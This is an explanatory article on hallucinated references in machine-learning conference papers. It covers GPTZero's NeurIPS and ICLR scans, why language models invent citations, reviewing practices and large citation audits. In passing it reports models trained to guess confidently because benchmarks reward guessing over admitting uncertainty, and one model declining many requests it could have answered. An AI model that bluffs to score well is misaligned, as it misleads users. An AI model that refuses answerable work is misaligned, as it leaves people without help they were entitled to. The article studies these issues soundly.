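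The NeurIPS board suggested an innocent explanation in its statement to Fortune. Authors might have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it for the BibTeX entry. The *AutoSciDACT* correction fits this explanation well, as do the references to EndoGSLAM and AirSLAM in *NFL-BA*, because in each case the authors meant to cite a real work but the entry contained errors.

Tests of LLMs make the board's suggestion more plausible. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how well three models could write BibTeX entries for 931 real papers. The models could search the web, and all three came out after the NeurIPS 2025 submission deadline. They got 83.5% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The share of entirely correct entries rose to 78.3% when the models revised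 their entries against authoritative records.

The board's explanation less clearly covers entries with no recognisable original. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on a Columbia University statistics blog, recounts an anecdote in which an LLM added a reference that nobody asked for. Jessica's friend, rushing to meet a deadline, gave the LLM a complete and correct reference list and asked it only to fix the formatting. It added a nonexistent paper, listing the friend and several renowned researchers as authors. The story is second-hand and doesn't show how often this happens.

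An author's explanation is more convincing when it comes with the real source, as *AutoSciDACT*'s did. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes a case unrelated to NeurIPS in which an author said she might have used "a placeholder version of citations" and sent in a new list of 21 sources. Retraction Watch could confirm that only four of them existed.

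The four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied all required authors to disclose any use of generative AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations. In one paper, a genuine reference had a web address ending in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. Its authors had disclosed using AI only to correct their grammar. Bienz and colleagues say that nobody can prove a false citation came from an LLM without such a tag or a confession. None of the web addresses in GPTZero's table has such a tag.

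### Do the AI-text labels help?

GPTZero's text detector flagged 22 papers, but it labeled 20 of them only as a probable mix of human and AI writing. A mix does not necessarily mean heavy AI use, so the labels do not support Edward Tian's remark about heavy AI use in around half of the papers.

The labels do not match the citations well either. The detector flagged none of the four papers with the most false references, and 64 of the 100 entries are in papers it did not flag. Flagged papers average 1.6 entries each, and the others average 2.2. Ansari takes the 13 false references in one paper as a sign that its authors relied on AI throughout the writing, but the detector did not flag that paper's text.

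It is also unclear whether 22 of 51 is a high share, because GPTZero has not said how many of the other 4,790 papers its detector flagged. AI-assisted prose may be common in the field. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS reports that another detector, Pangram, flagged every section in 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) as probably containing AI-generated text. NeurIPS warns that this does not mean AI wrote every word.

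Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show where the references came from. Some researchers write every sentence themselves and use an LLM only to format the reference list, while others use it to polish their prose and take their references from a database.

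## Why do language models invent references?

An LLM without a search tool cannot look papers up, so it writes references from patterns it learned in training, and some of the works it cites do not exist. A search tool prevents most of these inventions, but the references still contain many wrong details.

### How a model writes a reference

LLMs process text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, developers adjust the model until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next in a huge collection of documents. The collection contains millions of reference lists, so the model learns their format well. It also learns which researchers publish together and what titles in a field sound like. But no step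 checks the finished reference against a record of real papers.

One of the entries that Shmatko and colleagues list shows how this can go wrong. *Learning World Models for Interactive Video Generation* cites "Structure-aware video generation with latent diffusion models", a 2023 arXiv preprint by Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer. The three are real researchers who have published together, but not under that title. Nobody has explained where the entry came from. An LLM working from memory could have built it like this:

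1. The sentence that needs a reference is about generating video, and Esser's name often appears in papers on that subject.
2. After "Patrick Esser, Robin", the likeliest surname is "Rombach", with Ommer to follow, because the three wrote a widely cited paper on image generation in 2021.
3. The title combines familiar phrases. Esser was the lead author of a real 2023 paper called "Structure and content-guided video synthesis with diffusion models", and all three co-wrote "High-resolution image synthesis with latent diffusion models".
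4. Many papers in this field first appear on arXiv, so "arXiv preprint" is a likely continuation.
5. The model can get the year and month at the start of the arXiv number right by following the pattern, but no pattern supplies the five-digit serial number after them.

The arXiv number in the entry, 2303.07332, belongs to an unrelated paper. arXiv numbers each month's papers in order and was receiving well over 10,000 a month by 2023, so a made-up serial number like 07332 almost always matches a real paper.

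Experiments show the same split between easy and hard details. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without search to supply a missing reference in passages from biomedical papers. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. The wrong lists typically had the right first author followed by invented co-authors, probably because most papers mention earlier work as "Esser et al.", so first authors' names appear in text far more often than the others. The reference in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* has the same pattern, with one real author followed by four false ones.

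Models could also be repeating false references from their training data, as Ansari suggested, but Topaz and colleagues found little sign of this. In 50 of their 69 passages, they removed a reference they had earlier identified as fabricated, and the models rarely reproduced it. The models' titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost none of the identifiers matched.

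### Why facts seen once set a floor on errors

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of the four at OpenAI, offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. Any model that writes text can also do the sorting, if we count a statement as labelled true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting. A model that cannot tell real references from false ones will therefore write false ones.

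According to Kalai and colleagues, the errors come from fitting a model to a body of text. Their proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time, so the errors would also occur in a system that produced whole sentences at once. People often blame hallucinations on token-by-token writing, reasoning that a model has to finish any sentence it has begun.

Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example, and an article's first page number is a similar kind of fact. A model can reproduce such a fact if it was in the training data, and otherwise can only guess. How often it has to guess depends on how many of the facts that users ask about were missing from the data.

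The answer comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. This rate estimates the chance that the next question will be about a fact absent from the training data.

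Suppose the training data has 100 million statements, each giving the first page number of an article. Of these, 80 million are about well-known articles that appear repeatedly, and 20 million are about articles that appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. If users ask about articles in the same proportions, about one question in five will be about an article that was not in the data. With 1,000 possible page numbers, a guess will nearly always be wrong, so the model will be wrong about 20% of the time.

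The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, has some small corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. In the example, E is 999 and N is 100 million, so the corrections subtract 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points and leave a floor of 18.3% minus δ.

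The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and the probability of those answers in the training text. Training on text alone tends to bring δ close to zero. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text poorly, and its δ would be large. The floor therefore applies to base models, which have had only this first stage of training. Developers can later reduce errors below it.

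*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, uses references to non-existent articles as its opening example of the problem. The theory fits page numbers and arXiv serial numbers, which are close to arbitrary, better than it fits venues, because a model can often infer the likely venue from the subject.

Tests support the central prediction that models do better on facts they have seen often. Xu and colleagues also asked 13 LLMs for references in computer science and found that the models repeatedly cited the same famous papers correctly, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a design for image-analysis networks. Of the references the models dated to 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and many of the newest came out after the models were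 trained. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, all ten models tested made more errors when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones.

### Why models rarely answer "I don't know"

After the first stage, developers train models further to make them useful, and compare them on standard tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give some. They argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess.

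They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, which is nine points for t = 0.9. A model with a 30% chance of giving the right reference would gain 0.3 points on average by guessing under the usual rules, but would lose six with the nine-point penalty (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9).

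Kalai and colleagues base this part of the argument on reasoning about incentives, and did not train models under both sets of rules to compare them. But the results of Topaz and colleagues are consistent with it. Of the 26 models they tested, 24 declined to give a reference in fewer than 3% of responses. The other two were Anthropic models: Claude Haiku 4.5 declined in 15% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 52%. Opus 4.8 also had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10% of all responses, or 21% of those in which it gave a reference.

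Opus 4.8's caution probably led it to decline many requests that it could have answered correctly. It declined or invented a paper in 62% of its responses, so it named a real one in at most 38%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 78%.

Asking for references seems to matter too. When *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* asked the models its questions without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

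### How often do models invent references?

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked all 636 references in short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on three mental disorders. Of the 176 references it produced, 35 (20%) were to non-existent works, 64 had errors and 77 were fully correct. The study received wide attention because more than half of the references were false or contained errors. The "more than half" in Mallett's (2025) headline, *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, includes both the invented references and the inaccurate ones. GPT-4o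 invented 6% of its references on depression and nearly 30% of those on the two less familiar disorders.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. It is more relevant to NeurIPS 2025, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model when authors were writing their submissions in spring 2025.

Several larger tests followed in 2026. Most gave the models no search tool, but *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could search the web.

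| Test | Models | Request | Search | References | Not traceable to a real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13, from 2024–25 | 10 to 30 works at a time in 40 areas of computer science | On and off | 331,809 | 14–95% |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | 10, mostly small | Works on topics in four fields | Off | 69,557 | 11–57% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26, from 2023–26 | The missing reference in a biomedical passage | Off | 24,518 responses | 10–98% |
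| Hell and colleagues | 3, from mid-2025 | Up to 50 papers for each of eight physics projects | On | 641 | 3% overall |

The ranges are so wide partly because the tests include very small models. Ministral 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, did worst in the test by Topaz and colleagues. The five models in their test that came out in 2026 invented 35% of references and got every detail right in 32%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with every detail right in 55% of responses, compared with 48% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These passages were unusually hard because, where the original reference was fabricated, there may have been no suitable real paper to find.

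The average rate also varied by subject in the test by Xu and colleagues, from 29% for research on language processing to 80% for research on digital libraries. No model did well in every subject.

Rates like these also count some garbled references to real papers as inventions. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models fill in missing citations in real papers, then examined 100 titles from GPT-5.1 that matched no record. Of these, 51 were real works with inaccurate titles, 28 were inventions, and 21 were correct titles that the search had missed. For the older and weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 were inventions. Better models thus seem to garble real papers more often than they make papers up, which is another reason to suspect that some of the 66 "total fabrications" at NeurIPS were garbled references to real papers.

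The newest models can cite almost perfectly from memory when the set of sources is small and familiar. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai law. Without search, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cited one non-existent section in 4,940 citations, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one in 3,692. They might not do as well with academic papers, because there are far more papers than laws in any one country. Legal texts also quote the same sections over and over, so few sections would be singletons in Kalai and colleagues' sense.

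### What does a search tool change?

Search mostly eliminates references to works that don't exist. Of the 641 references that Hell and colleagues checked, only 22 were invented, 21 of them by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. ChatGPT Deep Research, which runs many searches before it answers, invented none. But 64% of the references were to real papers with at least one wrong detail, most often the first author. In July 2026 Hell and colleagues repeated one of the eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were correct in every detail, though 40 references on one topic are too few to give a reliable error rate.

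Rao and Callison-Burch gave three search-equipped models the titles and first authors of real papers and asked for BibTeX entries, which is about the easiest request an author could make. The models invented only 1.8% of the details. They left out 10.1%, got 3.5% partly right, and took 1.0% from other papers.

The models were still much more accurate on highly cited papers, getting 93% of the details right compared with 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. For page numbers, the figures were 93% and 41%. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Poor search results must also explain part of the gap, because GPT-5 got 60% of the details right for AI papers from 2025 and 35% for those from 2026, even though its training data ended before either group appeared.

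Even with the right record in its context, an LLM writes the reference out again token by token and can make mistakes. Programs that copy the record directly avoid these mistakes, which is why Rao and Callison-Burch's entries improved so much after being checked against such records. Giving models a fixed list to choose from also works. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models picked about ten references from a list of real papers, and each model's average rate of citing something outside the list was at most 1.2%.

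Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten search-equipped systems and found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. The systems that carry out long research tasks did worse on average than those that search once and answer, mainly because Google's did badly. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, dead links fell below 1%.

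A model with a search tool also has to use it. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from switching search on, but they accessed the models through an outside service and warn that the setting may not have activated the developers' own search tools. In *NitiBench+*, some small models that seldom or never used their search tool invented around a fifth of the sections they cited.

### How do such references get into papers?

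The best-documented habit is taking citation suggestions from an LLM while drafting, for instance for the related work section. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 75 of the 86 who answered the question said they used AI tools in their research. Of those 75, 13 (17%) admitted that they had cited papers suggested by an AI tool without reading them. Those papers may have been real, but someone who opens every paper before citing it would notice one that doesn't exist.

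Most researchers do not seem to get their references from LLMs. In the same survey, 73% said they relied on Google Scholar's "Cite" button, 18% on publishers' websites and 5% on copying from other papers, which leaves about 5% for everything else, including LLMs. Researchers may, however, underreport habits that embarrass them. Xu and colleagues also write that participants who used AI inserted more invalid citations, but a survey about habits cannot show this.

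In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a very large collection of papers. They found that untraceable references mostly appeared a few at a time among real ones, and were more common in papers whose abstracts showed signs of LLM use. They infer that LLMs suggest a mixture of real and false references and that authors accept some without checking. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not observe anyone writing.

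The NeurIPS board's explanation is that authors partly described a reference to an LLM and asked it for the BibTeX entry. This is conjecture for every paper in GPTZero's table except perhaps *AutoSciDACT*.

There is even less evidence about tools that write whole papers automatically. Shmatko and colleagues point out that open-source versions became more popular in 2025, especially around the NeurIPS and ICLR deadlines. Xu and colleagues also suspect such tools, but neither team shows that any particular author used one.

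The number of false references per paper suggests that most authors did not have an LLM write their whole reference list. GPT-4o invented 20% of the references it wrote for Linardon and colleagues without search. At that rate, a list of 50 would contain about ten false references, and only one paper in GPTZero's table, with 13 entries, has that many. A paper with two false references would have taken about ten from an LLM. Some papers may have taken more, because GPTZero's list is incomplete and a tool with search would invent fewer references.

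## Why did reviewers not catch them?

NeurIPS does not seem to have asked its reviewers to check references, and few reviewers do so unasked. Authors may also have added some of the false references after the reviewers had finished.

### What did NeurIPS ask reviewers to do?

NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) gave reviewers five weeks, from 29 May to 2 July, to write their reviews. Reviewers had to summarise each paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and score its quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also gave an overall score from 1 to 6 and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Two weeks of discussion with authors and area chairs followed in August.

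The review form mentions citations only once, in a question about whether it is clear how the work differs from earlier work, "with relevant citations provided". That question prompts reviewers to look for missing references rather than false ones. Three of the five confidence levels also let a reviewer admit to not checking the mathematics and "other details" carefully.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that NeurIPS had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. No such instruction appears in the guidelines or in the conference's policy on LLMs. The guidelines do ask reviewers to report "unethical or suspect behavior" to the area chair. The LLM policy (NeurIPS, 2025) makes authors responsible for their references and lists citing LLM-generated references without checking them as a violation. A reviewer who had read both could have worked out that a nonexistent reference was worth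 reporting. NeurIPS may have sent the instruction by email or in notes to area chairs. Without its wording, it is unclear whether reviewers had to look for false references or only report any they noticed.

The quickest way to check a reference is to open its link, but NeurIPS advised reviewers to be cautious about opening links in papers because the sites might be unsafe or might record a visitor's IP address.

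The penalties for bad reviewing did not cover references either. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues (2025) announced in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* that late reviewers would temporarily lose access to the reviews of their own papers. Grossly negligent reviewers could have their own papers rejected, and the organisers rejected 11 for this reason. But their example of a low-quality review was a placeholder, and a reviewer who submitted a thoughtful review on time but ignored the reference list would not have risked a penalty.

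### How long would checking take?

NeurIPS's program chairs report 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 submissions but do not say how many papers each reviewer handled. Ansari puts the number of reviews per paper at three to five. At four, each reviewer would have reviewed an average of 4.2 papers. The average was the same at ICLR 2026, where the organizers counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers.

Suppose a paper has 50 references, and a reviewer spends one minute searching for each and comparing its details. If the first search doesn't find two of them, and the reviewer spends another ten minutes on each, checking the paper's references takes 70 minutes.

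| Reviews per paper | Papers per reviewer | Time to check all references |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4.9 hours |
| 5 | 5.3 | 6.1 hours |

These estimates depend heavily on the assumed search time and number of references. At two minutes per search, the middle figure rises to 8.4 hours. Xu and colleagues found an average of 39 references in papers from eight conferences, which would lower every figure in the table by about a fifth.

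Ten minutes may be too little for a difficult reference. Xu and colleagues had their 16 assistants check each flagged reference at least twice, which came to about 316 checks per person in roughly a month. If the assistants worked full time, each check took around half an hour on average, but they may well have worked less.

A reviewer could check every citation in their assigned papers in five hours spread over five weeks, although Ansari argues that the volume of submissions makes this "practically impossible". More submissions need not mean more papers per reviewer, because NeurIPS required every submission to nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. The stronger objection is that checking would be a poor use of experts' time. GPTZero found false references in about one accepted paper in 95, so reviewers working at this rate would spend about 110 hours for each affected paper they found.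 Each paper's four reviewers would also be doing the same clerical work.

Growth may have made false references harder to notice in another way. According to NeurIPS, recruiting on this scale increases the chance that inexperienced reviewers handle a paper, and some new topics don't yet have enough qualified reviewers. The organisers also relied less on reviewers' bids for papers in 2025, because some people had abused the bidding system. A specialist might question an unfamiliar title, but a reviewer from a neighbouring field would expect not to recognise many of them.

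### Would a quick check have been enough?

Reviewers can find a false reference without checking every one. The next table shows the chance that a reviewer who checks five random references from a list of 50 finds at least one false one. The last column assumes four reviewers each do this independently.

| False references in the list | One reviewer | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 34% |
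| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 13 | 79% | 99.8% |

Most papers in GPTZero's table have only one or two entries, so spot checks would miss many of them. The paper with 13 entries is harder to explain. If its false references were already in the submission, its reviewers probably either looked up fewer than five references each or found a false one and let it pass.

The survey by Xu and colleagues suggests that reviewers often don't check references and don't always report suspicious ones. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 77% said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. Asked what they would do about a suspicious reference, 44% of respondents said they would ignore it or look into it privately without telling anyone. Of all 94 researchers surveyed, 91.5% held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations, and only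 3% held reviewers responsible. The sample of reviewers is small, and because people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, the true share who check thoroughly may be even lower.

Ansari argues instead that false references pass the quick tests a busy reviewer might apply, because the title suits the subject, the link opens a real paper, or the authors' names are familiar. This may be true of some entries, but Ansari has no evidence that reviewers applied any of these tests. The two entries credited to "Firstname Lastname" in *SimWorld-Robotics* would have failed at a glance, so either nobody read that part of the list closely or the entries were not yet in the version under review.

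### Would an LLM have helped?

NeurIPS did not allow reviewers to share submissions "with anyone or any LLMs", so they could not upload a paper to ChatGPT or to GPTZero's tool. Pasting in only the reference list would probably also have broken the rule. Reviewers could still look up cited titles by hand, since NeurIPS explicitly allowed them to use Google Scholar.

Some reviewers ignore such bans. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, that randomly assigned some reviewers to either a complete ban on LLMs or a policy that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. The experiment did not test whether LLMs helped reviewers find false references.

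An LLM on its own might not have been much help in checking references in 2025. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, mostly from that year, to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit of published papers. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than chance. Xu and colleagues had switched on search, but through the same outside service that may not have activated it properly. Some of the newer models and specialised programs that Kim and colleagues tested did much better.

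The ban also applied only to reviewers. NeurIPS could have run its own check of the references, as ICLR did for its 2026 conference.

### Were the false references there during review?

Shmatko and colleagues write that at least three reviewers missed the false references in each paper. The team scanned only accepted papers, however, and reviewers read the versions submitted in May. Authors learned of their acceptance on 18 September and then prepared the final, camera-ready version. Reviewers do not normally check that version, so they probably never saw references that were first added to it.

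Comparing the submitted and final versions of the 51 papers would show whether the hallucinated citations were there when reviewers read them. Neither GPTZero nor Ansari made this comparison, and nobody else seems to have published one.

*NFL-BA* has the clearest history. Its false "Neuralrgb-d" reference was already in a preprint posted five months before submission, so reviewers almost certainly received it. The authors added the garbled AirSLAM reference after posting the preprint, so it may not have been in the version under review.

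Authors have good reasons to add references late. Reviewers often ask them to discuss more related work, and NeurIPS allowed ten pages of content in the final version, up from nine at submission. An author who needs several new references in a hurry might well ask an LLM for them. Some of the 100 entries could plausibly have been added this way, but there is no evidence that any particular one was.

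NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussions of accepted papers, so anyone can check whether a reviewer questioned a reference or asked for more references.

GPTZero's choice of papers may also make reviewers look worse than they were. A false reference could not appear in the table if a reviewer spotted it and the authors removed it, or if the paper was rejected. Zhao and colleagues found that preprint moderation and journal publication catch only a fraction of non-existent references in the wider literature, but the fraction caught at NeurIPS is unknown.

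### What did the ICLR scan find?

GPTZero's earlier scan avoids part of this problem because it covered papers that were still under review. In December 2025, Esau and colleagues checked 300 of the roughly 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, and staff confirmed a hallucinated citation in 50 of them. The table lists exactly 50 papers, with one example from each, although the headline reads "over 50".

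According to Esau and colleagues, three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and "most" of them missed the false citation. Some reviewers may have noticed it, but Esau and colleagues do not say whether GPTZero read the reviews to check.

Two of the 50 papers had an average score of 8 out of 10, high enough to make acceptance very likely. These scores are not typical of the list, though Ansari and GPTZero both emphasise them.

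| Average review score | Papers |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 |
| 5 to 6 | 3 |
| 3 to 4.5 | 23 |
| Below 3 | 22 |

Reviewers evidently thought poorly of most of these papers, even if they overlooked the references. This may partly explain why GPTZero found a much lower rate among accepted papers at NeurIPS.

The false references in the best-rated papers were also hard to spot. One of the two papers that scored 8 cites "Segment everything everywhere all at once", a real paper, with a completely wrong list of authors. The other cites a well-known test of LLMs, "Measuring massive multitask language understanding", and gets the first three authors right and the next seven wrong. A reviewer who recognised either title would have had little reason to read the names.

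The 50 papers are 16.7% of the sample. Some press reports give 20%, a figure that is not in GPTZero's report and may be the same result rounded up. If GPTZero had picked the 300 papers at random, the true rate would probably lie between 13% and 21%, so 20% would be possible. But Esau and colleagues call the papers only "a sample set" and do not explain how they chose them. If they started with papers that looked AI-written, for example, 16.7% would be higher than the true rate.

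Other figures suggest that 16.7% is too high a rate for ICLR as a whole. It would mean about 3,250 affected submissions, but Esau and colleagues predicted only that they would find "100s". ICLR ran its own check and rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, yet it desk-rejected just 779 submissions (4%) for violations of all kinds. If 3,250 were right, about 2,500 more affected papers would have to be among the 5,042 withdrawn submissions or have been missed by ICLR's check. The scan shows that reviewers can miss hallucinated references in papers they are reading, but it can't be used to estimate an overall rate for ICLR.

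### Do reviewers miss other mistakes too?

Some reports on the NeurIPS findings add that mistakes in machine learning papers have risen by more than half since 2021. An online summary of a story in The Register, for example, links growing use of AI tools to a 55% increase in "substantive errors". The figure appears to come from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). That paper counted mistakes other than hallucinated citations and did not measure AI use.

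Bianchi and colleagues ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). One LLM listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that differ between the text and a table. A second LLM removed false alarms from the list.

| Venue | Mistakes per paper, earliest year | Mistakes per paper, 2025 | Increase |
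|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 10% |

Mathematical mistakes made up 54% of the total and mistakes in the text 31%. The rest were in tables and figures, or were cross-references to the wrong equation, table or figure. There was no category for false references, and the checker had no search tool to look them up.

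The number of mistakes rose by 55%, but most were minor, so "substantive errors" is the wrong term for them. The increase is also uncertain because it is based on about 100 NeurIPS papers per year, and because NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024, which gave the checker more pages to search. The number of mistakes still rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper.

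They also tested the checker's accuracy. People reviewed 316 mistakes it had reported, all from papers in which it had reported at least one potentially serious problem, and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had deliberately inserted into their own papers.

Still, the study shows that reviewers also miss the kind of mistakes they are supposed to look for. NeurIPS asks them whether a paper is technically sound. In one 2020 ICLR paper, a proof relied on a ratio of probabilities that does not exist for the kind of policy it considered. A human expert confirmed that this mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

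## How common are hallucinated citations elsewhere, and are they increasing?

Audits of recent papers have found that 0.4% to more than 5% contain at least one hallucinated citation, depending on the field and the method. The 1% that GPTZero found at NeurIPS is on the low side for a computing conference. The audits differ less on the trend. The rate hardly changed until about the middle of 2024 and has climbed steeply since.

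### The largest audit

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated between January 2020 and August 2025. The papers came from four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (mainly social sciences and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). The team used a random 10% of PubMed Central's recent articles.

They first searched for each cited title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, allowing for small differences in wording, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used an LLM to remove news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and to reread titles that software had extracted badly. That left 1.54% without a match, which they searched for in Google Scholar.

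Many references that still had no match were real works missing from the databases, so Zhao and colleagues did not count every unmatched reference as hallucinated. Instead, they estimated how much the unmatched rate had risen since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

Suppose 0.3% of references had no match in November 2022 and 0.7% had none in August 2025. The 0.3% reflects ordinary errors and gaps in the databases, so the estimated rate of hallucinated citations in August 2025 is the extra 0.4%. In a month with 860,000 references, that would be about 3,400 citations. This method estimates the total but does not identify which references are hallucinated.

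A change in what authors cite could distort the comparison. If they started citing more work from journals that the databases cover badly, the unmatched rate would rise without any help from LLMs. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this with a regression:

U = α + ε(month) + γ(venue) + η

U is 1 if a reference has no match and 0 if it has one. The constant α sets the starting level, γ is the difference typical of the cited journal or conference, and η is random variation. ε is the month's excess over November 2022 in the share of references without a match, after accounting for the other terms. Multiplying ε by the number of references that month gives the estimated number of hallucinated citations.

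| Archive | Papers | References | Estimated hallucination rate, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PMC number seems to be for the whole archive, because 0.27% of the sampled references would be only about 800 a month.

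The estimate that received the most attention, 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, is much less precise than it looks. The data stop in August, so Zhao and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the monthly numbers and projected the rest of the year. Even if the monthly number had stayed at its August level, the last four months would make up more than a third of the year's total.

Slow indexing could also inflate the estimate. Papers from 2025 cite many works from the same year, which the databases may not have added yet, while works cited in 2022 have had years to be added. The best evidence against this is a manual check in which eight students, without using LLMs, searched for 100 unmatched references from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025. For all four archives, the share they judged to be hallucinated agreed with the estimate, though with samples of 100 the margin of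 error is around ten percentage points either way.

Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The method excludes the 18% of references without a title, and it counts any reference with a real title as genuine, even if the other details are wrong. It would therefore have passed the *SimWorld* entry that credits WebVoyager to John Doe and Jane Smith.

Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions in journals and estimated that 85% of the hallucinated citations remained. Journals in the top tenth by citation impact had the lowest rates and those in the bottom tenth had the highest, with no clear relationship in between.

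### Who cites the false references, and who gets the credit?

Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Papers by one author or a small team had higher rates than papers by large teams.

Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with papers from the same field and month that had none. After adjusting for ordinary errors, they estimated that last authors on papers with hallucinated citations had published less before 2023 than last authors on the comparison papers. The difference was 62% for papers on arXiv, 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PMC.

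By 2025 this gap had largely closed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LLMs help inexperienced or careless researchers write more papers. But early-career researchers usually publish more over time, so the gap would probably have narrowed anyway.

Hallucinated citations can still credit real people. Their author names were 22% less likely than names in real citations to match any researcher working on a similar subject. When they did match, the researchers had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, but Zhao and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

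This fits the way LLMs write references, since the names of prominent researchers appear most often in the training data. But part of the difference could come from the matching. If an LLM invents an author with a common name, the search may treat several people with that name as one very productive researcher. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only papers on subjects close to the citing paper's.

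The real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that LLMs recommended many of these references too. Alternatively, inexperienced authors may mostly know the famous papers in their field.

### Biomedical papers

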